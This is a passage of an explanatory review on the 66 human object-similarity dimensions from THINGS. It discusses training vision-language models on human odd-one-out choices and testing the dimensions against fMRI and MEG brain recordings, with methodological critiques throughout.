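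Newer models do not always match human similarities more closely. Studdiford and colleagues found that some open models matched them better than GPT-5.4 did, despite much lower scores on a reasoning benchmark. Models that had also learned from images had no advantage, and matched human similarities less well once the researchers adjusted for other factors. But the study included few multimodal models and gave them words instead of pictures. It also cannot show which named dimensions improved, because rotating a model's space to fit the human one mixes the dimensions.

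### Training models on the human dimensions

Du and colleagues suggested training models on human choices together with the dimensions behind them. E and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, did this in October 2026. They wanted multimodal models to learn which object people choose and why.

For each of 80,000 human choices, the researchers used a version of Mahner and colleagues' relevance score to find the dimension that affected the choice most. A language model then received the names and descriptions of the three objects and the name of that dimension, and wrote a short analysis. Each training example consisted of the photographs, this analysis and the person's answer. The researchers mixed these examples with about 229,000 general ones, such as image captions and questions about documents, so that the models would not lose other skills.

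They tested the models on 453,642 triplets left out of training, with a noise ceiling of 68.7 per cent:

| Model | Immediate answer | Step-by-step reasoning | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 41.5% | 53.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 40.5% | 52.3% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 37.1% | 55.4% | 56.2% |

The trained models also reason before they answer, so the fair comparison is with the middle column. The gains range from 0.8 to 4.7 percentage points, and the largest model gained the least. All three remain well below the 64 per cent that SPoSE reaches with the same dimensions. The test triplets were new combinations of objects already used in training, so the results do not show whether the training also helps with other objects.

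The models' performance on other tasks also changed. All three improved by 3 to 4 points on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images. On MMBench, a broader test of visual abilities, the 8B model stayed level, while the others lost 1.6 and 3.6 points. The largest losses were on questions about spatial relationships, where the 4B model fell from 67 to 49 per cent. Every model improved at judging the physical properties of objects, by up to 16 points. The general examples may have caused some of these changes, and training a model on only those examples would show how many.

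Do the gains come from the dimensions? E and colleagues compared different kinds of training, each on a single model:

| Training | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 56.6% | 56.2% |
| Choices with dimension-based analyses | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 56.6% | 59.3% |
| Choices with general reasoning | Qwen3-VL 4B | 53.4% | 47.6% |
| Choices with only the dimension's name | Qwen3-VL 4B | 53.4% | 42.8% |
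| Choices with dimension-based analyses | Qwen3-VL 4B | 53.4% | 56.8% |

In this form of training, the analyses evidently add something that the choices alone do not. Putting the dimensions in the prompt of an untrained model did not help either. When the prompt named the relevant dimension, agreement fell from 53.4 to 49.0 per cent, partly because the model sometimes listed properties endlessly and never answered.

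But large gains don't require dimensions. When Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted SigLIP's activations to human choices without using any named properties, its agreement with people rose far more. Training on choices alone may therefore have failed in the table more because of how a model learns from short text answers than because human choices lack the needed information.

The way E and colleagues select the dimension is also questionable. Their formula uses the absolute change in probability, so it can pick a dimension that made the choice less likely. In the earlier example with a lion, a beetle and a coin, suppose a participant picks the lion as the odd one out, a choice to which the model assigns a probability of 21 per cent. Removing the animal dimension raises this probability to 51 per cent, while removing roundness lowers it to 13 per cent and removing metallic shine to 19 per cent.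 The animal dimension causes the largest change, so the training text would give it as the reason for the choice. But the lion and the beetle are both animals, and the participant more likely paired the beetle with the coin because of their shape. Since even the best models fail to predict about a third of human choices, this could affect many examples. Using the signed change, as Mahner and colleagues did, would avoid the problem.

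The written analyses also have flaws. An independent model judged a sample of them and found that 93 per cent used the assigned dimension, but only 73 per cent were factually correct and 70 per cent logically supported the answer. In one published example, the dimension is food and the objects are a corset, bacon and a piggy bank. The analysis connects the piggy bank to food because the savings in it could buy some, and concludes that the corset is the odd one out. A person might well have paired the bacon with the piggy bank because both are associated with pigs.

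E and colleagues argue that the gains despite such flaws show the strength of the human dimensions. But any fluent text comparing the three objects on a single property might help. The existing controls do not rule this out, because the general reasoning and the bare names differ from the analyses in form as well as content. A control with the dimensions shuffled between triplets would. If wrong dimensions gave the same gain, the gain would not depend on the content of the human dimensions.

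The researchers also report that training made the 4B model's internal similarities more like those in the brains of four people who had viewed natural scenes. However, they set all negative changes to almost zero before drawing their brain maps, so the maps can show only improvements. They say the negative changes were tiny, which readers could check if they had a map of the original values.

Even if the brain result holds, it does not show that the trained models' choices depend on the 66 dimensions. A model could learn to write about redness before it answers and still base its choice on the object's category. To test this, researchers could fit dimensions to the trained models' choices and measure how often colour, texture and shape determine those choices. They could also leave the colour dimensions out of the training texts and see whether agreement with people falls specifically for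 triplets that people judge by colour.

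## Testing the dimensions against brain activity

The 66 human dimensions describe choices people made while looking at three photographs, with time to think. Brain recordings can show whether the same dimensions also describe how the brain responds to a single object shown for half a second, when people aren't asked to compare it with anything. Oliver Contier gives the example of a rocket in the Max Planck Society's *People think in many dimensions at a time*. When people saw one, their brain activity reflected that it was a vehicle, but also that it was grey and long, could fly and had to do with fire.

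The evidence comes mainly from two sets of recordings in THINGS-data. One used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen to show where brain activity changes. The other used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the weak magnetic fields of active neurons and shows when activity changes. Hebart and colleagues recorded three people with fMRI and four others with MEG, for 12 sessions each. The participants only had to spot occasional computer-generated pictures of objects that don't exist, so they had no reason to compare the real objects with one another.

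### Predicting the response to a photograph

Contier, Baker and Hebart (2024), in *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system*, analysed the fMRI recordings, in which each participant saw 8,740 photographs of 720 objects. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, small cubes of tissue that were 2 mm wide in this study. An encoding model predicts each voxel's response from a description of the image, here its 66 loadings:

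$$\hat{y}_v = b_v + \sum_{f=1}^{66} w_{vf}\,x_f$$

The loading of the image on dimension *f* is $x_f$, the weight of that dimension for voxel *v* is $w_{vf}$, and $b_v$ is a constant. A regression finds the weights that best fit the voxel's responses to the training images. Here is an invented voxel with a weight of 0.8 for "animal", 0.5 for "fluffy" and −0.3 for "metallic", and a constant of zero:

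| Photograph | Animal | Fluffy | Metallic | Predicted response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koala | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.70 |
| Beetle | 1.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.93 |
| Saucepan | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | −0.48 |

The weights are the voxel's tuning. This voxel responds more than usual to animals and soft things, and less than usual to metal. Because the regression fits all the weights together, each weight describes the effect of one dimension with the others held constant.

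With 66 adjustable weights, a model can fit some of the noise in its training data, so it must be tested on new images. Contier and colleagues fitted the weights to 11 sessions, predicted the twelfth, and repeated this until every session had served as the test. They also used 100 photographs that participants saw in every session to estimate the noise in the recordings and correct for it. If only 20 per cent of a voxel's variation depends on the image, a model that explains 5 per cent of the variation accounts for a quarter of what any model could explain. This correction is standard, but it magnifies errors for voxels where little of the variation depends on the image. Contier and colleagues caution that only much larger datasets could show whether the results would hold with less noise.

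The loadings for individual photographs, which came from CLIP, predicted brain responses better than one set of loadings per object. This could be because they were more accurate, but CLIP's own features may also have contributed, as with the ChatGPT dimensions. Contier and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP may have helped some dimensions more than others and suggest measuring people's loadings for every image instead.

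### Where the predictions succeed

Predictions were most accurate in the lateral occipital and posterior ventral temporal regions, which process objects and lie at the side and underside of the back of the brain. They were also better than chance in early visual cortex, where cortical visual processing begins, and in parts of the dorsal visual and frontal regions. Earlier studies that compared whole similarity matrices had found that brain activity matched perceived similarity mainly in the higher visual areas.

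Much of this discrepancy probably arises because an encoding model can weight the dimensions differently for each voxel, while a comparison of similarity matrices can't. A voxel in early visual cortex may respond only to fine patterns and colour, and the model can predict its response by giving large weights to "grid-like" and "colourful" and almost none to "food". The result therefore shows that people's choices partly depend on features that early visual cortex also detects, but not that this region groups objects as people do.

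These dimensions also correlate with simpler features that are not in the model. A photograph of a wire grid contains many sharp edges, and edges alone activate early visual cortex. Contier and colleagues did not compare their predictions with those of a standard model of edge detection. They argue that such a comparison could not settle whether the brain detects these features because they are useful for behaviour. It could still show how much the 66 dimensions improve predictions of brain activity once edges are taken into account.

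Maps of the weights reproduced much of what neuroscientists already knew about visual cortex. The fusiform face area (FFA) responds most strongly to faces, the extrastriate body area (EBA) to bodies, and the parahippocampal place area (PPA) to scenes. The weights for the "head-related" and "body-part-related" dimensions distinguished the face and body areas. Dimensions for furnishings, transport and the outdoors had high weights in scene areas, presumably because many THINGS photographs have natural backgrounds. A food dimension had high weights next to the fusiform gyrus, where other researchers had recently found responses to food.

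Some maps were new. Unlike the general animal dimension, the dimension for bugs and other small non-mammals had no response in the face and body areas. The "thin or flat" dimension had a pattern spread widely over the cortex, which a researcher starting with a list of likely categories might never have looked for.

To interpret each area's full set of weights, the researchers searched all 26,107 THINGS photographs for those whose loadings best matched it. The best matches were faces for FFA, body parts for EBA and scenes for PPA. For the earliest visual areas, they were colourful images with fine, repeating patterns. Participants had not seen most of these photographs in the scanner, and the model was fitted without information about which areas prefer faces.

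Most maps were similar in all three participants, although those for "feminine (stereotypical)", "hobby-related" and "foot/walking-related" were not. The maps were also largely similar in three people from an independent dataset, BOLD5000. Three people are enough to show that a pattern isn't peculiar to one brain, but not how common it is. If only 37 per cent of the population had a pattern, three randomly chosen people would all have it 5 per cent of the time. If 61 per cent had it, the same would be true of six people.

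### Dimensions compared with categories

Many neuroscientists hold that higher visual cortex mainly sorts objects into categories. Contier and colleagues tested this view against theirs by building two encoding models. One described each image by 52 categories, such as bird, clothing, vehicle and human face, with a 1 if the image contained a member and a 0 if not. The other used the 30 dimensions most closely related to those categories, so the category model had more numbers to work with. The researchers then divided the explained variance into a part that either model could explain and the parts that only one could. The table gives the median for a voxel, corrected for noise:

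| Explained by | Early visual areas | Face, body and scene areas |
|---|---|---|
| Either model | 4% | 19% |
| Dimensions only | 8% | 10% |
| Categories only | About 1% | 2% |

Categories explain very little beyond what the dimensions already explain. But the comparison favours the dimensions, and the number of predictors doesn't offset this. Photographs of a red apple and a green apple get the same category labels but different loadings, because CLIP predicted the loadings for each photograph separately. Some of the dimensions' advantage must come from such differences within a category, especially in early visual areas, where the dimensions explain twice as much variance alone as they share with the categories. A fairer comparison would use graded category scores from CLIP or return to one set of loadings per object. The published result is good evidence against a code made only of all-or-nothing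 categories, but weaker evidence against one made of graded categories.

### Tuning in face, body and scene areas

If visual cortex responds to many graded dimensions, areas devoted to faces or bodies need an explanation. Contier and colleagues propose that they are places where only a few dimensions matter. They measured this with a sparseness score for the weights of each voxel, after removing negative weights:

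$$s = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \sum_f w_f \big/ \sqrt{\sum_f w_f^2}}{\sqrt{n}-1}$$

With *n* = 4 dimensions, weights of (1, 0, 0, 0) give a sparseness score of 1, (3, 1, 0, 0) gives 0.74, and four equal weights give 0. Face and body areas had the highest scores in all three participants. Scene areas also had sparse tuning, but less consistently, and early visual cortex had clearly mixed tuning.

The researchers then looked for other regions with high sparseness and found two. One, in front of FFA, was tuned to animal faces but had no preference for human faces in two of the three participants. The other, in the orbitofrontal cortex behind the forehead, was tuned to sweet food, which fits earlier work on food and reward. They picked both regions by looking at the maps, so the animal-face region in particular needs confirmation in other people.

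*Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* derived dimensions for the same areas directly from brain responses, without using any similarity judgements. Leonard van Dyck, Martin Hebart and Katharina Dobs split the responses of four people in the Natural Scenes Dataset into non-negative dimensions, each with one loading for every image and one for every voxel. They repeated the fit 100 times per area and kept the dimensions that recurred across runs and could be matched between all four people with an average correlation above 0.3.

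| Area | Consistent dimensions | Variance explained | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFA | 8 | 33% | faces, groups of people, animals, food, text |
| EBA | 20 | 39% | whole bodies, hands, sports, food, transport |
| PPA | 10 | 29% | open scenes, indoor scenes, furniture, food, people |

The most consistent dimensions concerned each area's preferred category, but even FFA had dimensions for food and text. If these came from voxels at the edge of the area that hardly prefer faces, the voxels with the strongest preference should have the sparsest tuning. The correlation between strength of preference and sparseness was near zero in EBA (−0.03) and PPA (−0.01), and weak and not statistically significant in FFA (0.23). Highly face-selective voxels also responded to dimensions for bodies and animals.

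This is consistent with the finding that such areas are sparsely tuned, because an area can depend on fewer dimensions than the rest of visual cortex and still depend on more than one. Contier and colleagues compared these areas with the rest of visual cortex, whereas van Dyck and colleagues compared voxels within one area. They chose not to compare sparseness between areas because non-negative factorisation favours sparse solutions anyway.

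The eight FFA dimensions could also all be versions of a single scale of how face-like an image is. But the food and text dimensions recur in four different people, which wouldn't happen if they were only what remained after removing a face scale. The eight response profiles were very similar until the researchers subtracted the average profile from each, which lowered the similarities to about −0.13. This drop is weaker evidence against a single scale, because subtraction alone produces it. Subtracting the average makes the eight profiles add up to zero, and eight profiles of equal size that add up to zero always have an average similarity of −1/7, or about −0.14.

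A voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. A voxel that responds to faces, bodies and animals may contain neurons with mixed tuning, or separate groups of neurons that each respond to one of the three. Van Dyck and colleagues accept that recordings at a finer resolution could reveal more specialised tuning.

### When each dimension appears

Teichmann, Hebart and Baker (2026), in *Dynamic Representation of Multidimensional Object Properties in the Human Brain*, used the MEG recordings, which cover all 1,854 objects with 12 photographs each. They reversed the direction of prediction by using a regression to estimate each photograph's loading on one dimension from the signals at 271 sensors around the head. They did this for every moment after the photograph appeared, again training on 11 sessions and testing on the twelfth. The correlation between estimated and actual loadings shows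 how much information about the dimension the signals contain at each moment.

Information about the dimensions appeared after about 80 milliseconds. By 100 milliseconds, the signals of at least three of the four participants carried information about 56 of the 66 dimensions, and by 150 milliseconds about 65. Averaged over all dimensions, it was greatest at around 300 milliseconds. The time courses fell into two broad types:

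| | Early peak | Late peak |
|---|---|---|
| Time of peak | About 125 ms | About 300 ms |
| Examples | white, red, green, colourful, thin or flat, plant-related | people and bodies, food, transport, farm-related |
| Sensors | Mostly at the back of the head | Spread over the head |
| After the photograph disappears | Often a second peak | Usually no second peak |

Most dimensions were of the late type, though many of these also had a smaller early peak. The researchers grouped the time courses into five clusters, but the number depended on a threshold they describe as arbitrary. The contrast between an early, sharp peak and a slow rise did not depend on the threshold.

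The early dimensions are mostly visual and the late ones mostly conceptual, in line with earlier evidence that the brain processes appearance before meaning. "Plant-related" is an apparent exception, but its signal at 125 milliseconds may reflect only colour, since plants are mostly green. The regression estimated each dimension separately, so it could use anything in the signal that tends to accompany plants. An early peak therefore shows when something correlated with a dimension becomes available, which may be well before the brain registers the property in the dimension's name.

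Teichmann and colleagues also trained the regression on one participant and tested it on another. It worked well across participants for early signals. For later signals it worked less well on most dimensions, with a marked drop at about 200 milliseconds, though it worked well on colour dimensions throughout. They suggest that concepts differ more between people than visual impressions do. Anatomy could also explain the drop. A regression trained on one person works on another only if the same brain activity produces the same pattern at the sensors. Late signals come from many places, and the folds of the cortex differ from person to person, so the patterns could differ even if the concepts were identical. The colour dimensions don't rule this out, because their signals come mostly from the back of the head. Aligning the participants' signals before the test would help to separate the two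 explanations.

These analyses also used CLIP to predict loadings for individual photographs. When the researchers instead used one set of loadings per object, the correlations were lower but the overall pattern was similar. In an earlier version of the study, Teichmann, Hebart and Baker (2025, *Dynamic representation of multidimensional object properties in the human brain*) specified that the pattern was similar particularly for the more semantic dimensions. This makes sense because photographs of an object all show the same kind of thing but may differ in colour. The timing of the semantic dimensions is therefore unlikely to result from using CLIP, while the evidence for visual dimensions depends more on it.

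*Multidimensional dynamics of object representations in the human visual system* (2026) reports that the number of dimensions along which brain responses distinguish objects peaks within 100 milliseconds, then declines over several hundred milliseconds. This peak comes before most of the nameable semantic dimensions reach theirs.

### Dimensions taken from the recordings

An encoding model can only find properties included in its description of the images. Van Dyck and colleagues avoided this limit in three brain areas by factorising the recordings themselves. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) applied a similar method to the ventral, lateral and dorsal streams, three routes that carry visual information forward from the back of the brain. Most of the components responded to recognisable categories, which the researchers confirmed with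 ratings from online participants. Components from the hidden layers of neural networks mostly grouped images that look alike.

This bears on whether parts of visual cortex share the visual bias of networks such as VGG-16. These three streams seem to be less visual than the networks. Van Dyck and colleagues likewise found little sensitivity to colour, texture or shape in face, body and scene areas. Early visual cortex would no doubt give a different result. The comparison with the networks, though, is based on inspecting the components, without blind ratings like those Mahner and colleagues used for VGG-16.

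Mahner and colleagues also factorised similarities from macaque recordings and human brain scans, and the top images for each dimension again formed coherent groups. They fitted each dataset separately, so researchers still have to match the dimensions to learn which ones appear in both brain data and odd-one-out choices. The macaque recordings would be especially useful for this because they cover the same 1,854 objects as the odd-one-out task.

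In *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025) looked for response patterns that different people share, without requiring them to be sparse or non-negative. Across visually responsive cortex, the strongest dimension roughly separated images with people from images without. The researchers could see no theme in the weaker ones. The variance shared between participants declined across dimensions along a power law, in the THINGS recordings too, much as Gauthaman and Bonner found for the 66 human dimensions. Methods that keep only consistent and interpretable dimensions therefore describe the strongest part of the brain's response and leave out many weaker dimensions.

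### Which axes the brain uses

Accurate predictions can't show that the brain uses these 66 axes. Let *X* be the table of loadings, *B* the table of weights and *A* any invertible matrix. Then

$$XB = (XA)(A^{-1}B)$$

so a regression without a penalty on its weights makes the same predictions from the mixed loadings *XA*. This allows even more alternatives than the rotations that leave odd-one-out choices unchanged, because *A* may also stretch the axes.

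Suppose a voxel has a weight of 2 for "animal" and 0 for "round". We can replace these dimensions with their sum and their difference. The voxel then has a weight of 1 for each new dimension, because (animal + round) + (animal − round) = 2 × animal. The predictions are identical, but the voxel now seems to respond equally to two properties instead of to one.

The example also shows why the sparseness results are more informative about the axes than prediction accuracy. Sparseness depends on the choice of axes, and after a random rotation most voxels would have mixed weights. Face and body areas respond to only a few of the 66 dimensions, which suggests that some of these dimensions, such as "head-related", lie close to directions that matter in those areas. Researchers could test this by rotating the dimensions at random many times and comparing the sparseness scores. Tuning in early visual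 cortex is mixed, so the scores there don't support the same conclusion.

Recovering the known face, body and scene areas is not enough reason to favour the 66 dimensions either, because another set of interpretable features evidently recovers them too. *Prototypes of the Mind* (2026) describes images by a set of learned visual prototypes and predicts fMRI responses as weighted sums of them. The prototypes with the highest weights matched the known preferences of face, body and scene areas, although the method had no information about where those areas were.

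Watson, Aveyard and Andrews (2026) argue in *Statistically efficient neural encoding of natural object variability shapes the temporal dynamics* that the brain uses mixtures of the 66 dimensions. Because the dimensions are correlated, they compressed them into five components, chosen to predict brain responses as well as possible. They tested these components on the MEG recordings and on recordings from 48 people made with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity at the scalp. The components reliably predicted both sets of recordings and resembled those from their earlier analysis of the fMRI data. Each component combined visual and semantic properties, and none corresponded neatly to a standard distinction such as animate versus inanimate.

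Their design also addresses several objections to the earlier studies. The EEG data come from far more people. The researchers averaged the responses to each object's 12 photographs and used the loadings fitted to human choices, so their analysis didn't rely on CLIP. They also trained on 1,236 objects and tested on 618 others, whereas the main MEG study tested on new photographs of the same objects. The link between the dimensions and brain activity therefore doesn't depend on a network or on testing with objects used in training. However, the EEG participants saw ten images a second, which may have cut short later stages of processing.

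The case for mixtures is weaker. Watson and colleagues propose that the brain saves effort by coding properties that usually occur together, such as being an animal and being furry, as one. But their method finds the combinations of dimensions that vary most strongly with the recordings. If animals are usually furry, it will tend to combine the two even if the brain represents them separately. The choice of five components is also somewhat arbitrary. For EEG, predictions generally kept improving as the researchers added components up to the maximum of ten, and they settled on five partly because four or five matched well between participants. They then rotated the components to align them across people, so the exact axes are partly a matter of convention. Recording responses to images that separate the properties, such as fur coats and hairless cats, would show whether each has its own effect.
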